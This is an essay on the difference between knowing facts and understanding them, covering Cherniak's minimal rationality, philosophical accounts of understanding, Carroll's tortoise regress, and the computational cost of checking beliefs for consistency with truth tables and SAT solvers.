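# Knowing many facts and understanding them: what a reasoner with limited computation can hold and use

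## Facts, understanding and limited reasoners

Philosophers, logicians and computer scientists have all studied the difference between having information and being able to use it. A student who can recite the rules for solving an equation may go wrong as soon as the letters change, while another who remembers fewer rules but can say why each one works can handle an equation of an unfamiliar shape. A driver may know the stopping distances by heart from the theory test and still follow too close in the rain. People would say the first student lacks understanding, but the driver may understand and fail to apply what he knows.

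There are two questions here. The first is whether understanding is more than knowing many facts. Here, understanding means grasping how facts depend on one another well enough to explain, infer and handle new cases. Philosophers disagree about whether that is just further knowledge, such as knowledge of causes, or an ability that no list of facts supplies. The second question is what a reasoner with finite memory, speed and time can do with the facts it has. The answers affect each other. A reasoner with unlimited time could work out everything that follows from its facts, and might gain much of what we admire as understanding just by doing so.

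### Four places where a known fact can go to waste

To use a fact, a reasoner has to store it, retrieve it when it matters, deduce something from it together with other facts, and act on the result. Each of these steps can fail while the others work.

In *Minimal Rationality*, the philosopher Christopher Cherniak (1981) imagined a man who believes that it is raining and that if it rains the dam will break. The man also believes that he is below the dam and would drown if it broke, and he does not want to die. Yet he never concludes that the dam will break, so his beliefs do not lead him to flee. In this version he fails to make a deduction, but with small changes to the story he would drown for other reasons.

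Suppose he read an engineer's warning about the dam two years ago and has since forgotten it. That is a failure of storage, and he can't make up for it by reasoning well that night.

Or suppose he could repeat the warning to anyone who asked about the dam, but the sound of rain makes him think only of the washing on the line. He has both beliefs, but they never come to mind together. Cherniak uses the term compartmentalisation for people's habit of recalling different groups of beliefs in different kinds of situation and seldom comparing them. Recalling some facts can also make related ones harder to recall. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents* describes a 1999 experiment in which Macrae and MacLeod gave people 20 invented facts about a fictional island. One group then practised ten of them, and later recalled those ten better, and the other ten worse, than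 a group that had practised none. The likely explanation is that recalling one memory suppresses its competitors.

In Cherniak's case, the man may think of both beliefs at once and still conclude nothing from them. Cherniak thought this would be at best a freakish exception for such an easy inference, but other inferences are harder. Suppose that if one particular person is late, everyone will be angry. It follows that if everyone is late, everyone will be angry. Cherniak gave this inference in logical symbols and expected people to find it much harder than inferring "if not q then not p" from "if p then q", although both start from a single premise.

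Finally, the man may correctly deduce that the dam will break and tell a neighbour, but drown because he doesn't leave. The line between deducing and acting is a little blurred. Cherniak counted an appropriate action as itself a conclusion that the action is desirable, provided that the agent's beliefs and desires cause it in the right way. Even a child too young to speak can reason in this sense. But a person can conclude that the dam will break without concluding that he had better leave.

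An observer on the hill cannot tell these men apart just by watching, because each is still at home when the water arrives. A man who has lost the memory cannot answer a direct question about the dam. If a reminder is enough to send him running, he had stored the fact but failed to retrieve it. If he has both sentences in front of him on paper and still draws nothing from them, he failed at deduction. A good score on a recall test is therefore evidence about storage and retrieval under questioning, but about very little else.

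Cherniak asked how much reasoning someone must do to count as having beliefs at all. We predict what people will do by crediting them with beliefs and desires. If believers did not have to draw any conclusions, these predictions would be empty, because any behaviour would fit any beliefs. Requiring believers to draw every useful conclusion would also leave us unable to predict anything, because no human being would qualify. Cherniak concluded that a believer must draw some, but not necessarily all, of the apparently useful conclusions. On this view, someone who never made inferences like the one about the dam would not believe that it was raining, however readily he agreed that it was. A single lapse would not rule out the belief, since people overlook things daily and we still credit them with beliefs.

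If Cherniak is right, storing a fact is not wholly separate from using it, because stored sentences count as beliefs only if the reasoner sometimes draws conclusions from them. The four-way split still describes particular failures in a reasoner that works most of the time.

A reasoner can also draw endless sound inferences from which it learns nothing, a difficulty that is easy to miss in the dam story because the useful conclusion there is so obvious. From any belief p, it can infer "p and p", then "p and p and p", and so on. Cherniak concluded that it is rational to leave most sound inferences undrawn, because drawing them takes time from things that matter more. A limited reasoner therefore needs a sense of which questions to try to answer from its beliefs. It cannot get that sense by first reasoning about every candidate question, because it would never begin answering any of them.

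### Consistency, consequence and limits

A sentence is a logical consequence of others if there is no possible situation in which they are all true and it is false. A set of beliefs is consistent if all of them could be true together, even if none of them is. "The dam will break" follows from the man's two beliefs because those beliefs and "the dam will not break" cannot all be true. So any method for detecting inconsistency can also test whether one sentence follows from others.

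A set of beliefs can be inconsistent even if no two of them conflict. Suppose someone believes that rain will break the dam, that it is raining, and that the dam will hold. Any two of these could be true together, so the person can find the inconsistency only by considering all three. Cherniak called this a tacit inconsistency, to distinguish it from an explicit one, in which someone believes both a sentence and its denial.

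An agent's explicit beliefs are the ones it actually holds, and its implicit beliefs are everything that follows from them. Even a few explicit beliefs have infinitely many consequences. In standard formal models of knowledge, the agent believes all of these consequences, an assumption called logical omniscience.

No physical reasoner comes near that. Every one is a bounded agent, meaning a reasoner with finite memory, speed and time. Psychologists have estimated some of these limits in humans. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, George Miller argued in 1956 that short-term memory holds about seven items, give or take two, and later work by Cowan suggested that the figure might be as low as four. A single item can contain several words, however. Eight separate words such as "dog", "yellow", "park" and "city" are hard to keep in mind, but paired into phrases like "yellow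 dog" and "city park" they take up only four places. Grouping lets a person hold more of the same list at one time, which at least hints that the organisation of facts matters as well as their number.

Philosophers disagree about what such limits imply for standards of good reasoning. Some think the standard is a perfect reasoner, whom real people should match as closely as they can. Others reply that nobody can have a duty to do the impossible. Cherniak went further and held that a reasoner with limited time would be irrational even to try to draw every useful conclusion.

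### How the work grows

How much a limit matters depends on how quickly the work grows with the size of the task. If a method has to deal with n items and the number of steps rises as a fixed power of n, such as n² or n³, the growth is polynomial. If each new item multiplies the number of steps, as with 2ⁿ, the growth is exponential.

| Items (n) | n² steps | n³ steps | 2ⁿ steps | Time for 2ⁿ steps at a billion a second |
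|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 1,024 | about a millionth of a second |
| 50 | 2,500 | 125,000 | about 1.1 × 10¹⁵ | about 13 days |
| 100 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 | about 1.3 × 10³⁰ | about 40 trillion years |

Better hardware hardly helps with the exponential column. A machine a thousand times faster can handle about ten more items in the same time.

Computer scientists usually treat polynomial growth as feasible and exponential growth as infeasible. This convention has known exceptions, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* explains. A method that takes n¹⁰⁰⁰ steps is polynomial but too slow to use, while 2 to the power of 0.000001n is exponential but comes to only two steps for a million items. The convention has lasted because the methods people find for problems they care about seldom have running times like these.

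### Satisfiability, P and NP

Satisfiability, the standard example of a hard problem, is the question of whether a given set of sentences can all be true together. It is also the hard problem that matters most for keeping beliefs consistent. The sentences are built from basic statements, each either true or false, using words like "and", "or", "not" and "if". For the man below the dam, the two basic statements "it is raining" and "the dam breaks" give four combinations of true and false. If he believes that rain will break the dam, that it is raining and that the dam will hold, he can check all four and see that each makes at least one belief false. With 100 basic statements, there are 2¹⁰⁰ combinations to check, as in the last row of the table. Engineers face the same problem when they check whether the requirements for a circuit board can all be met at once.

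P is the class of yes-or-no problems that some method can solve in a polynomial number of steps, even on the hardest instance of each size. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has short evidence that a reasoner can check in polynomial time. Satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether a set of sentences can all be true together, is in NP because the evidence for a "yes" is an assignment of true and false values, which a reasoner can check sentence by sentence. Nobody knows a way to give short, easily checked evidence for every "no". A conclusion follows from a set of premises when the premises and the denial of the conclusion cannot all be true together, so showing that it follows means establishing a "no".

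A route through Sweden illustrates the gap between finding a good solution and ruling out a better one. According to Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?*, Keld Helsgaun found a round trip through 24,978 Swedish places in March 2003. Anyone with the data could check its length. Researchers proved that no shorter trip existed after another fourteen months and the equivalent of about 85 years of processing on one computer. A problem that is hard in general can therefore still be solved for a single enormous instance. Similarly, some methods for satisfiability work quickly on many of the instances that arise in practice.

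Satisfiability is also NP-complete, which means that it belongs to NP and that a polynomial-time method for all its instances would yield one for every other problem in NP. No such method is known. Whether one exists is the P versus NP question, which was still open in December 2026, although work by AI systems that autumn had changed much of the research around it.

In October OpenAI refuted the exponential-time hypothesis, a 1999 conjecture on which researchers had based many other results. It held that satisfiability needs exponential time even when every condition has the form "A or B or C", where each letter stands for a basic statement or its denial. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), from Lance Fortnow and Bill Gasarch's blog Computational Complexity, gives the new bound for conditions of any fixed length: the exponent is no longer proportional to n, the number of basic statements,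 but to n · log log n / √(log n). This grows only slightly more slowly than n, and the running time is still far above any polynomial. The bound also omits a constant factor in the exponent, so it can't be used to estimate the running time for 100 statements.

On 23 November, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof that VP ≠ VNP, an analogue of P ≠ NP about how many additions and multiplications certain algebraic calculations require. Aaronson (2026) wrote in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* that it had been considered a warm-up for P versus NP since the late 1970s. The October result shows that satisfiability is somewhat easier than many had assumed, and the November one shows that a related kind of calculation is hard. Neither settles P versus NP. Aaronson (2017) argued in the survey *P ?= NP* that it is reasonable to conjecture that P and NP differ.

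It is easy to overstate how much the P versus NP question matters to a bounded agent. If P equalled NP, and the method were fast in practice as well as polynomial, an agent could check very large sets of beliefs of this simple kind for consistency. If P does not equal NP, no method can do this quickly in every case, though many cases may remain easy. Either way, the result concerns deduction, and the man below the dam needs only a single step of it. The result has no bearing on whether he remembers the warning when it rains.

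### Reasoners far abler than people

The same limits apply to minds much better than ours. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* (2014), defined a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly outperforms humans in virtually every cognitive domain of interest. This definition does not require omniscience, and a superintelligence that met it would still be a bounded agent. Cherniak had argued decades earlier that even a creature with the resources of the whole galaxy, and all the time until the heat death of the universe, would face limits of the same kind.

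The nine cases below test whether reasoners that have the relevant facts, from a child to a superintelligence, can also use them to explain things, keep them consistent and work out what follows from them. Where a reasoner cannot, the cases test which step failed and whether more memory, more speed or a better arrangement of the same facts would have fixed the failure.

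## The child who is told why the house burned down

In a case the philosopher Duncan Pritchard discussed in 2009, a man learns that faulty wiring burned down his house, and he understands how it happened. When his young son asks why the house burned down, the man tells him, but the boy has no conception of how faulty wiring might cause a fire. The boy seems to know why the house burned down, because he believes a true explanation from someone he has every reason to trust. Pritchard concluded that the boy still does not understand why it burned down.

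The boy can repeat the explanation to anyone at school who asks. But he can only guess whether the house would still have burned if someone had switched off the electricity the night before. His father would give the same cause for the fire, but he can answer that question at once.

The case concerns understanding why one thing happened. *Understanding in Epistemology*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains that philosophers usually treat this separately from understanding a whole subject, such as house fires in general. The two are hard to separate here because the father understands this fire partly through what he knows about other fires.

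### What the boy cannot do

According to the philosopher Alison Hills, someone who understands why something happened can follow another person's explanation of it, explain it in their own words, and draw the conclusion from the cause. They can also do these things in new, similar cases. The boy lacks most of these abilities. If he heard that a neighbour's lamp had a frayed cable, he would not think of fire. The new cases matter most, because a child with a good memory could recite an explanation about sparks and timber without understanding it.

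Asking the boy whether he understands would not help much. People often believe they understand how the pedals drive a bicycle, or how a helicopter stays up, when they are quite wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) cites the psychologist Frank Keil for these examples.

Stephen Grimm's account of understanding suggests why such abilities go with it. In *Understanding as knowledge of causes*, Grimm (2014) argued that a person who understands grasps the causal relationship in the world, rather than a sentence about it. He later added that someone who grasps a structure of causes can anticipate how a change in one part would affect the others. In a simple map of the fire, damaged insulation and a live current together produce sparks, and sparks and dry timber together produce a fire. Turning off the current would prevent the sparks and the fire but leave the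 insulation damaged. The father can work through changes like this in his head, while the boy's map has only a single arrow from "faulty wiring" to "fire".

Still, these abilities may only be signs of understanding. If the father lost his speech in a stroke, he could no longer explain the fire in his own words, but we would not conclude that he had stopped understanding it. He may also have these abilities because he knows things his son doesn't, such as that bare live wires can spark. The boy lacks both the facts and the abilities, so we can't tell from his case alone which lack keeps him from understanding the fire.

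### Facts that hang together

Other philosophers look at how a person's information fits together. Jonathan Kvanvig held that understanding requires beliefs that are mostly true, and that it differs from knowledge because the person must see how those beliefs explain and support one another. Catherine Elgin defined understanding more loosely, and by her own admission very roughly, as a grasp of a comprehensive body of information that is based on fact, responds to evidence, and lets a person draw nontrivial inferences.

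Elgin did not require all of the information to be true. Scientists understand real gases partly through the ideal gas law, which describes a nonexistent gas whose molecules have no size and do not attract one another. The father may likewise think of electricity as water running through a pipe, which is false but gets him to the right answer about the switch.

Both definitions explain why the boy falls short, since his one fact has almost nothing to connect with. They are less clear about what seeing or grasping a connection involves beyond believing that it exists. In *Towards a Knowledge-Based Account of Understanding*, Christoph Kelp (2017) tried to explain understanding without a special act of grasping. He held that a person fully understands a subject if her knowledge of it is complete and as well connected as possible. Everyone else understands the subject to the degree that they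 approach this.

Kelp added the second condition to account for a person who knows everything about a subject but learned each fact from a different informant and never connected them. She does not seem to understand much. She is a better test case than the boy because she isn't missing any facts.

Kelp meant more by "well connected" than knowing facts like "the damaged insulation caused the sparks", which complete knowledge would include. A person's beliefs must also be based on one another in a way that matches what she knows about which facts explain and support which. She could know that one fact is excellent evidence for another and still believe the second only because her cousin told her. If Kelp is right, the arrangement of her beliefs matters as well as their number, and she can't fix it just by learning that a better arrangement exists.

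Unlike Hills, Kelp does not treat skills as part of understanding. On his view, a person counts as understanding something if she knows enough that she could do the tasks that matter in the setting if she also had the skills. So the father who cannot speak still understands the fire. The standard also depends on the setting. Primary school teachers discussing a test may say that an eight-year-old understands human evolution, while a committee hiring a biology professor would say that the same child does not.

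### Perhaps the boy just knows too little

Paulina Sliwa (2014) gave a simpler diagnosis in *Understanding and Knowing*. She argued that a person understands why something happened if and only if they know why it happened, and that people understand better when they know more. If she is right, the father and son differ only in how much they know.

Sliwa supported this by asking what each could have thought before hearing the news. The father knows that people burn houses for the insurance money, forget candles, fall asleep holding cigarettes and leave heaters near curtains. He also knows several ways wiring can be faulty, and that faulty wiring can throw sparks or overheat whatever is next to it. The boy knows that people light some fires and that others just happen, as when lightning strikes a tree. So they learn different things from the same sentence. The father can now rule out the candle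 and the cigarette, and may wonder whether the fault was a frayed cable. The boy may learn only that nobody did it on purpose, and he can't rule out that faulty wiring makes televisions explode.

This suggests that hearing an explanation from someone else isn't what stops the boy from understanding. If a colleague arrives late and says only "traffic", everyone understands why, because they already know that traffic slows journeys. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a similar example from Grimm, who thinks people can pass understanding to listeners who have the right background.

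Sliwa holds that knowing why is enough for understanding why. Awkwardly, this means that if the boy knows why the house burned down, he also understands why. Sliwa accepted this for a boy who has some idea of what faulty wiring is, and said that such a boy understands a little. A boy with no idea of what it is knows only that something the grown-ups call "faulty wiring" caused the fire. He knows that the sentence is true but not what it means, so he neither knows nor understands why the house burned down.

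Ordinary speech gives some support to each side. It sounds natural to say that John knows why the house burned down but doesn't understand why, which Sliwa had to explain as an ambiguity in "knows why". It sounds contradictory to say that Jane understands why a drug works but doesn't know why, as one would expect if understanding requires knowledge. Michele Palmira (2019) replied in *Defending Nonreductionism About Understanding* that this usage can also fit the opposite view, and that Sliwa's theory leads to a vicious infinite regress.

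Sliwa is surely right that the boy lacks many facts, and anyone who wanted to help him would start by supplying them.

### What happens when he learns more

Suppose the father explains that the insulation had worn off two wires inside a wall. When bare wires carrying a current come close together, sparks can jump between them. Sparks can set dry timber alight, and the wall had a timber frame. The boy learns all four facts and can recite them. With these facts, most children old enough to follow the explanation would probably work out for themselves that there would have been no fire with the electricity off.

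But imagine a boy who recites all four sentences and still can't answer the question about the switch. His father adds that without a current there would have been no sparks. The boy memorises that too but doesn't use it, and a sixth sentence seems unlikely to work any better.

Lewis Carroll, the author of *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, published a dialogue about this predicament in 1895. In Carroll's *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, the two characters discuss a step from Euclid's geometry, which in slightly simpler words goes like this:

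- (A) If two things each equal a third, they equal each other.
- (B) Two sides of this triangle each equal a third length.
- (Z) Those two sides equal each other.

The tortoise accepts A and B but not Z, and challenges Achilles to force it, logically, to accept Z. Achilles asks it to accept that if A and B are true, Z must be true. The tortoise has him write this down as a further premise, C, and gladly accepts it. It still does not accept Z. Achilles says that anyone who accepts A, B and C must accept Z, and the tortoise has him write that down as well. If we call the added rules R₁, R₂ and so on, they run as follows:

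- R₁: if A and B are true, Z is true.
- R₂: if A, B and R₁ are true, Z is true.
- Rₙ: if A, B and all the rules from R₁ to Rₙ₋₁ are true, Z is true.

Months later the two are still at it. The tortoise thinks they have reached a thousand and one steps, with several million to come.

Every rule in the notebook is true, but none of them helps the tortoise reach Z. A rule such as R₁ helps only a reader who accepts A, B and R₁ and then infers Z. The tortoise never takes that step, and each time Achilles writes the step down as a rule, he only gives the tortoise another premise. So at least part of the ability to infer cannot consist of holding more sentences.

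The dialogue drew no replies in Carroll's lifetime, according to Francine Abeles and Amirouche Moktefi's (2017) introduction to *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, though philosophers of logic now treat it as a classic. One reading is that the tortoise, who is being deliberately difficult rather than failing to understand, is asking what entitles anyone to draw a conclusion. The boy's case needs only the simpler point that someone could accept every relevant sentence and still conclude nothing.

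In the 1940s the philosopher Gilbert Ryle used Carroll's story to argue that knowing how to do something is different from knowing that certain things are true. A pupil can accept every rule of logic and still be unable to follow an argument, just as a person can memorise the maxims of good chess and still play badly. Philosophers still dispute Ryle's distinction. Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson argued in 2001 that knowing how to do something is a kind of knowing that something is true.

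### How small the missing ability might be

Carroll's regress does not show how much ability a reasoner needs. A machine could be built only to add Y to its notebook whenever the notebook contains some sentences and a rule of the form "if these are true, so is Y". Given A, B and R₁, it writes down Z. It draws the conclusion the tortoise would not, but few people would say it understands triangles. Its builders could write its operating rule in the notebook too, but the machine would still need some part that acts on the notebook's contents.

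Sliwa can accept everything in Carroll's story. Cherniak held that someone who never drew even easy conclusions would not count as having beliefs. If that is right, a tortoise that always behaved this way would not believe A and B, and so would not know them. Knowing facts would then require some ability to use them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a related point by the philosopher Emily Sullivan, that to know a traffic light is red, a person must be able to get the colour right if it changes. Because ordinary knowledge also requires abilities, needing them does not make understanding different from knowledge.

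Hills and others who think understanding is more than knowledge need to show that it takes more than this modest ability and enough facts. Their best evidence would be someone who had the facts and could make each single step when prompted, but still could not explain the fire or deal with the neighbour's lamp. It is easy to imagine a similar case, in which a pupil follows every line of a proof but is lost when the teacher asks for a similar one. Sliwa could say that the pupil is missing a fact about which steps are worth trying. But if the pupil learned that fact and still couldn't produce a proof, this reply would start to look like Achilles adding another premise to his notebook.

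### Understanding by luck

If understanding is a kind of knowledge, whatever destroys knowledge should destroy understanding too. Philosophers often test this with cases in which someone's belief is true by luck. In one case, a driver passes through a district full of fake barns and happens to look at the one real barn. He correctly believes he is looking at a barn, but many philosophers deny that he knows it, because he could easily have been wrong.

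Kvanvig's example concerns the Comanche, who dominated the southern plains from the late seventeenth to the late nineteenth century. He imagined a reader who could correctly answer any question about this dominance from memory. Most of the history books were wrong, but she happened to read the accurate ones, without any reason to prefer them. Kvanvig thought she would understand the subject without knowing the facts about it. In a later version, the reader's book is full of errors, and her dyslexia miraculously turns each one into a truth.

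Kelp doubted that the reader in the first version lacks knowledge. He compared her to a girl whose father picks her school because it has the nicest building, and it happens to be the only one nearby that teaches evolution. The girl was lucky, but she surely knows what she learned there. Sliwa described a detective who notices the decisive clue only because a big spider walks over it, but who still knows who the murderer is. If people can know things they were lucky to find out, the reader both knows about the Comanche and understands them, so her case is not an example of understanding without knowledge.

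The dyslexia version is harder to treat this way, because her beliefs are true only by accident. Critics of Kvanvig tend to deny that she understands. Grimm (2006), in *Is Understanding A Species Of Knowledge?*, argued that this kind of luck can prevent understanding just as it prevents knowledge. Pritchard took a middle position, holding that someone can understand an event after finding the one honest source among many misleading ones, but not from a deceiver's invented story that happens to be true. Experiments on how people judge such cases have given mixed results.

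Kelp also compared a biologist who has researched a phenomenon carefully with a sect leader who invents a theory of it to suit his own interests and, by chance, ends up with exactly the same beliefs. Kvanvig's account seems to imply that they understand the phenomenon equally well, but Kelp thought it obvious that the biologist understands it better. For a while the two would give the same answers to every question. Their answers would probably differ once they had to extend the theory to something new, because the sect leader would make up the next part too and would be unlikely to be right again.

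### Better and worse understanding

People disagree about the boy partly because they disagree about whether a little understanding counts as understanding. In *Better Understanding, Understanding Better*, Yu Wei (2026) builds a formal logic in which understanding comes in levels. At level 1, a person knows why something is so. Level 2 represents ordinary understanding, and higher levels represent scientific understanding. A person with ideal understanding meets the standard at every finite level.

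An earlier system of Wei's distinguishes the first two levels. Write t : φ for "t explains φ". A person knows why φ is true if there is some t such that she knows that t : φ. To understand why, she must also be able to explain why t explains φ, so there must be a second explanation, u, such that she knows that u : (t : φ). If φ is "the house burned down" and t is the faulty wiring, then u is the account of bare wires, sparks and timber. The boy has t but not u. Sliwa and Pritchard would agree about everything the boy has in his head, though Sliwa could call it a little understanding and Pritchard could call it none.

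In Wei's logic, vague explanations also support less understanding than specific ones. Someone who can say only that a forest fire came from lightning, arson, a campfire or a power line understands it less well than someone who can name the actual cause. Wei connects this with the idea that understanding compresses many facts, which is useful only if enough detail survives. People in this logic know every logical truth, as they do in the standard models, but they need not understand why each one is true.

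The levels put standards in order without measuring how far apart they are. Wei left open what makes one standard more demanding than another. Depending on the application, a more demanding standard might require explanations that are more specific, are better connected, or still hold when circumstances change. We can therefore use the logic to rank the father above his son without settling whether he ranks higher because of extra facts or extra abilities.

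## Checking 140 sentences for a contradiction

The boy whose house burned down had too few facts to connect. Someone with many facts also has to check that they can all be true together. Christopher Cherniak used a simple calculation to show how quickly this task can become too large for any physical machine.

The simplest way to check a set of beliefs for a contradiction is to go through every combination of true and false among the basic statements, which worked for the man below the dam. Logicians call these statements atomic sentences and list the combinations in a truth table, one per row. A checker can stop at the first row that makes every belief true, but must check every row to show that the set contains a contradiction. With 140 atomic sentences, the table has 2¹⁴⁰ rows, or about 1.4 × 10⁴².

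### What the number counts

The truth table for 140 atomic sentences has about 1.4 tredecillion (1.4 × 10⁴²) rows, each of which assigns true or false to all 140 sentences at once. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy mistakenly gives this as the number of pairs of beliefs that someone with 140 logically independent beliefs would have to check. Those beliefs form only 140 × 139 ÷ 2 = 9,730 pairs, and a person who compared one pair a minute would finish in about a month of working days.

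The beliefs also cannot be logically independent. Sentences are logically independent if every combination of true and false is possible for them, including the one in which they are all true. A set of logically independent beliefs is therefore consistent by definition and doesn't need to be checked. The atomic sentences are independent, and conflicts arise among the more complicated beliefs that people build from them.

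Comparing pairs would not be enough anyway, as the three beliefs about the rain and the dam showed. Another example is a desk with two drawers, which is easy to extend to more drawers. Suppose someone believes that at least one drawer contains a stamp, that the left drawer has none, and that the right drawer has none.

| Stamp in left drawer | Stamp in right drawer | "At least one has a stamp" | "None in the left" | "None in the right" |
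|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | false | false |
| true | false | true | false | true |
| false | true | true | true | false |
| false | false | false | true | true |

Any two of the three beliefs are true together in some row, but no row makes all three true. The same thing can happen with any number of beliefs. If someone believes that at least one of 139 drawers contains a stamp, and also believes of each drawer that it contains none, those 140 beliefs cannot all be true. Yet each of the 9,730 pairs is consistent, and so is every set of 139.

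### What a faster machine would gain

Cherniak (1988), in *Undebuggability and Cognitive Science*, did the calculation for 138 atomic sentences rather than 140. He imagined a computer that checks one row of the truth table in the time light takes to cross a proton, or about 2.9 × 10²³ rows a second, and runs for the whole history of the universe. He took this to be 20 billion years, though the current estimate is about 13.8 billion. In 20 billion years the computer would check fewer than 2 × 10⁴¹ rows, which is just enough to finish the table for 137 atomic sentences but not the one for 138, which has about 3.5 × 10⁴¹ rows. The Encyclopedia gives 20 billion years as the time an ultra-fast supercomputer would need for 140 sentences, but this was only the time Cherniak allowed. His computer would need about 150 billion years for 140.

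Today's largest supercomputers perform roughly 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations a second. A machine that checked rows at that rate would need about 4 × 10¹⁶ years for 140 atomic sentences, some three million times the age of the universe. A machine 10³⁰ times faster could handle only about 100 more atomic sentences in the same time, because each extra one doubles the table and 2¹⁰⁰ is about 1.3 × 10³⁰.

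If a method took n³ steps instead of 2ⁿ, the same increase in speed would let it handle ten billion times as many items. Dantas (2017), in *No rationality through brute-force*, based a rule for good reasoning on this contrast. As the available time increases, the lead of a reasoner with a polynomial method over one with an exponential method grows without limit. Dantas concluded that rational reasoners should use polynomial methods where they can, and linked such methods with a deeper understanding of the problem. But the argument is about what happens as time keeps increasing, and someone with only five atomic sentences to check loses little by writing out all 32 rows of the truth table.

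Cherniak claims that even a creature with a galaxy's resources would face limits of this kind. Suppose it turned each of the galaxy's roughly 10⁶⁸ atoms into one of his proton-speed computers and ran them all for 10¹⁰⁰ years, a common estimate of when the largest black holes will have evaporated. It could finish a truth table for about 660 atomic sentences.

### How much consistency a believer needs

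Cherniak used this calculation to argue against a view he associated with the philosophers W. V. Quine and Donald Davidson. On this view, we can interpret people only by treating their beliefs as perfectly consistent, apart from confusions they could correct. Nobody could make their beliefs that consistent by checking a truth table.

He reached his own standard by ruling out the alternatives, as he had done for drawing conclusions. A believer needs some consistency. If believers could hold any number of contradictions, we might know that a woman wants aspirin and believes the chemist's is open, and still have no idea whether she would go there, because she might also believe it is closed and act on that.

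Cherniak did not require full consistency, for the same reasons he had not required believers to draw every useful conclusion. No human would meet the requirement, and it would be irrational to try. Under his minimal consistency condition, a believer would remove some, but not necessarily all, of the contradictions that arose among her beliefs.

That covers a wide range between none and all. The philosopher Daniel Dennett had asked what could justify any particular standard short of perfection. Cherniak answered that the standard depends on the creature's psychology. We already have a rough theory of which inferences are feasible for people, and we expect them to make the easier ones more often. The standard remains vague, but Cherniak thought vagueness could be useful. For example, a host doesn't need to measure how fragile an antique chair is before telling a visitor not to sit on it.

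He also distinguished what people must do to count as having beliefs from what they ought to do. They ought to make every inference that is feasible for them and seems useful.

Cherniak allowed that a rational creature might find any particular inference too hard, however easy it seems to us, as long as it could make enough others. Evnine (2001), in *The Universality of Logic*, disagreed, arguing that every rational creature must have certain logical abilities. If Evnine is right, we can know part of what rationality requires of a creature before we learn anything about its psychology. Rationality still wouldn't require ideal consistency, because a creature that can take each simple step might be unable to take 10⁴² of them.

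### Why contradictions go unnoticed

A person can't think about even 140 beliefs at once. Cherniak (1983), in *Rationality and the Structure of Human Memory*, assumed that people can compare beliefs or reason from them only while they are together in short-term memory, which he took to hold about six items.

There are about 9.4 billion ways to choose six beliefs out of 140. Someone who checked one set of six every second without stopping would need almost 300 years to check them all. She would still miss the contradiction about the 139 drawers, because any six of those beliefs are consistent. She would see it at once if she summed up 139 of them as "none of the drawers has a stamp", but that summary is itself an inference from 139 beliefs.

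So people search their memories selectively. Cherniak compared long-term memory to a filing system, in which related beliefs tend to come to mind together. Suppose a woman tells her colleagues that she is free all day on the 14th, and tells her aunt that she will be at a cousin's wedding that day. She may sincerely believe both, if she recalls one when she thinks about work and the other when she thinks about her family. Her logic is sound, and she would notice the clash if anyone asked about both plans in the same conversation.

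Compartments can also hide useful conclusions. In one of Cherniak's examples, Smith knows that a flame can ignite petrol and that the match in his hand has a flame, but he still holds the match near a petrol tank to see whether the tank is empty. He was looking for a source of light, so he doesn't think of the match as something that starts fires. Cherniak also described microbiologists who knew, at least a decade before the discovery of penicillin, that moulds cause bare spots in bacterial cultures and that a bare spot means the bacteria are not growing there. They seem to have filed the first fact under laboratory nuisances and the second under theory, and did not ask whether moulds release something that stops bacteria.

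In 1960 the psychologist W. J. McGuire proposed that merely asking people to state related beliefs close together makes their beliefs more consistent. He called this the Socratic effect. Cherniak thought any creature with a memory like ours would need this effect to stay even minimally rational, because if beliefs in long-term memory do not interact, people can repair contradictions among them only by bringing them to mind together.

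Cherniak argued that any mind with a large memory needs compartments, not just a human one. He wrote that "global rationality requires some local irrationality." To act sensibly, a mind has to recall the relevant beliefs while it can still act on them. Searching the whole memory would take too long, and searching a random part of it would usually turn up nothing relevant. So the mind must store beliefs about the same subject together and search only where the answer is likely to be.

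The argument shows only that memory needs some grouping. As Cherniak recognised, it does not show that human memories are grouped in the best way, or even a good one. A mind with too many small compartments would break into unrelated fragments, and one with a few large, nearly isolated compartments might seem more like several people than one.

Compartments can also limit the damage from a contradiction. In standard logic, every sentence follows from a contradiction, because there is no possible situation in which the contradiction is true and the other sentence is false. By this rule, the woman with two plans for the 14th could conclude that the moon is made of cheese, but she never does. Cherniak likened compartments to a quarantine that keeps an error from spreading through the rest of a person's beliefs.

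### Quicker ways to check

The calculation with 140 atomic sentences assumes a truth table, which is a poor method for large problems. The table for the 139 drawers has 2¹³⁹ rows. But a child could find the contradiction by crossing off each drawer that is supposed to have no stamp and noticing that no drawers are left.

Programs called SAT solvers, after "satisfiability", work partly like this. A solver first draws all the conclusions that the sentences force. When it runs out, it guesses whether some atomic sentence is true or false and continues. If this leads to a contradiction, the solver identifies which guesses were responsible, records that they cannot all be right, and goes back to try something else. Each record can rule out an enormous number of rows at once. Engineers use solvers to check chip designs and software, and many of the problems they solve have millions of atomic sentences.

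These problems usually have a lot of structure, which can greatly reduce the work of checking. If 140 atomic sentences fall into 14 groups of ten, and no belief mentions sentences from two different groups, the checker can make a separate table of 1,024 rows for each group and needs only 14,336 rows in all. People's beliefs may be partly like this, since what they think about gardening seldom bears on what they think about the Ottoman Empire. If compartments followed such divisions exactly, checking each one separately would find every contradiction. The woman's compartments don't, because her work and family commitments have to fit into one calendar.

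Some restricted languages are easy to check in every case, including the one that allows only Horn clauses. These include facts, rules such as "if A and B, then C", and bans such as "A and B are not both true". The checker starts with the facts and goes through the rules repeatedly, adding the conclusion of each rule whose conditions are already established, until a pass adds nothing new. The beliefs are inconsistent if the result breaks one of the bans, and consistent otherwise. Every pass except the last adds at least one atomic sentence, so 140 atomic sentences and 1,000 clauses require at most 141 passes, or 141,000 clause checks.

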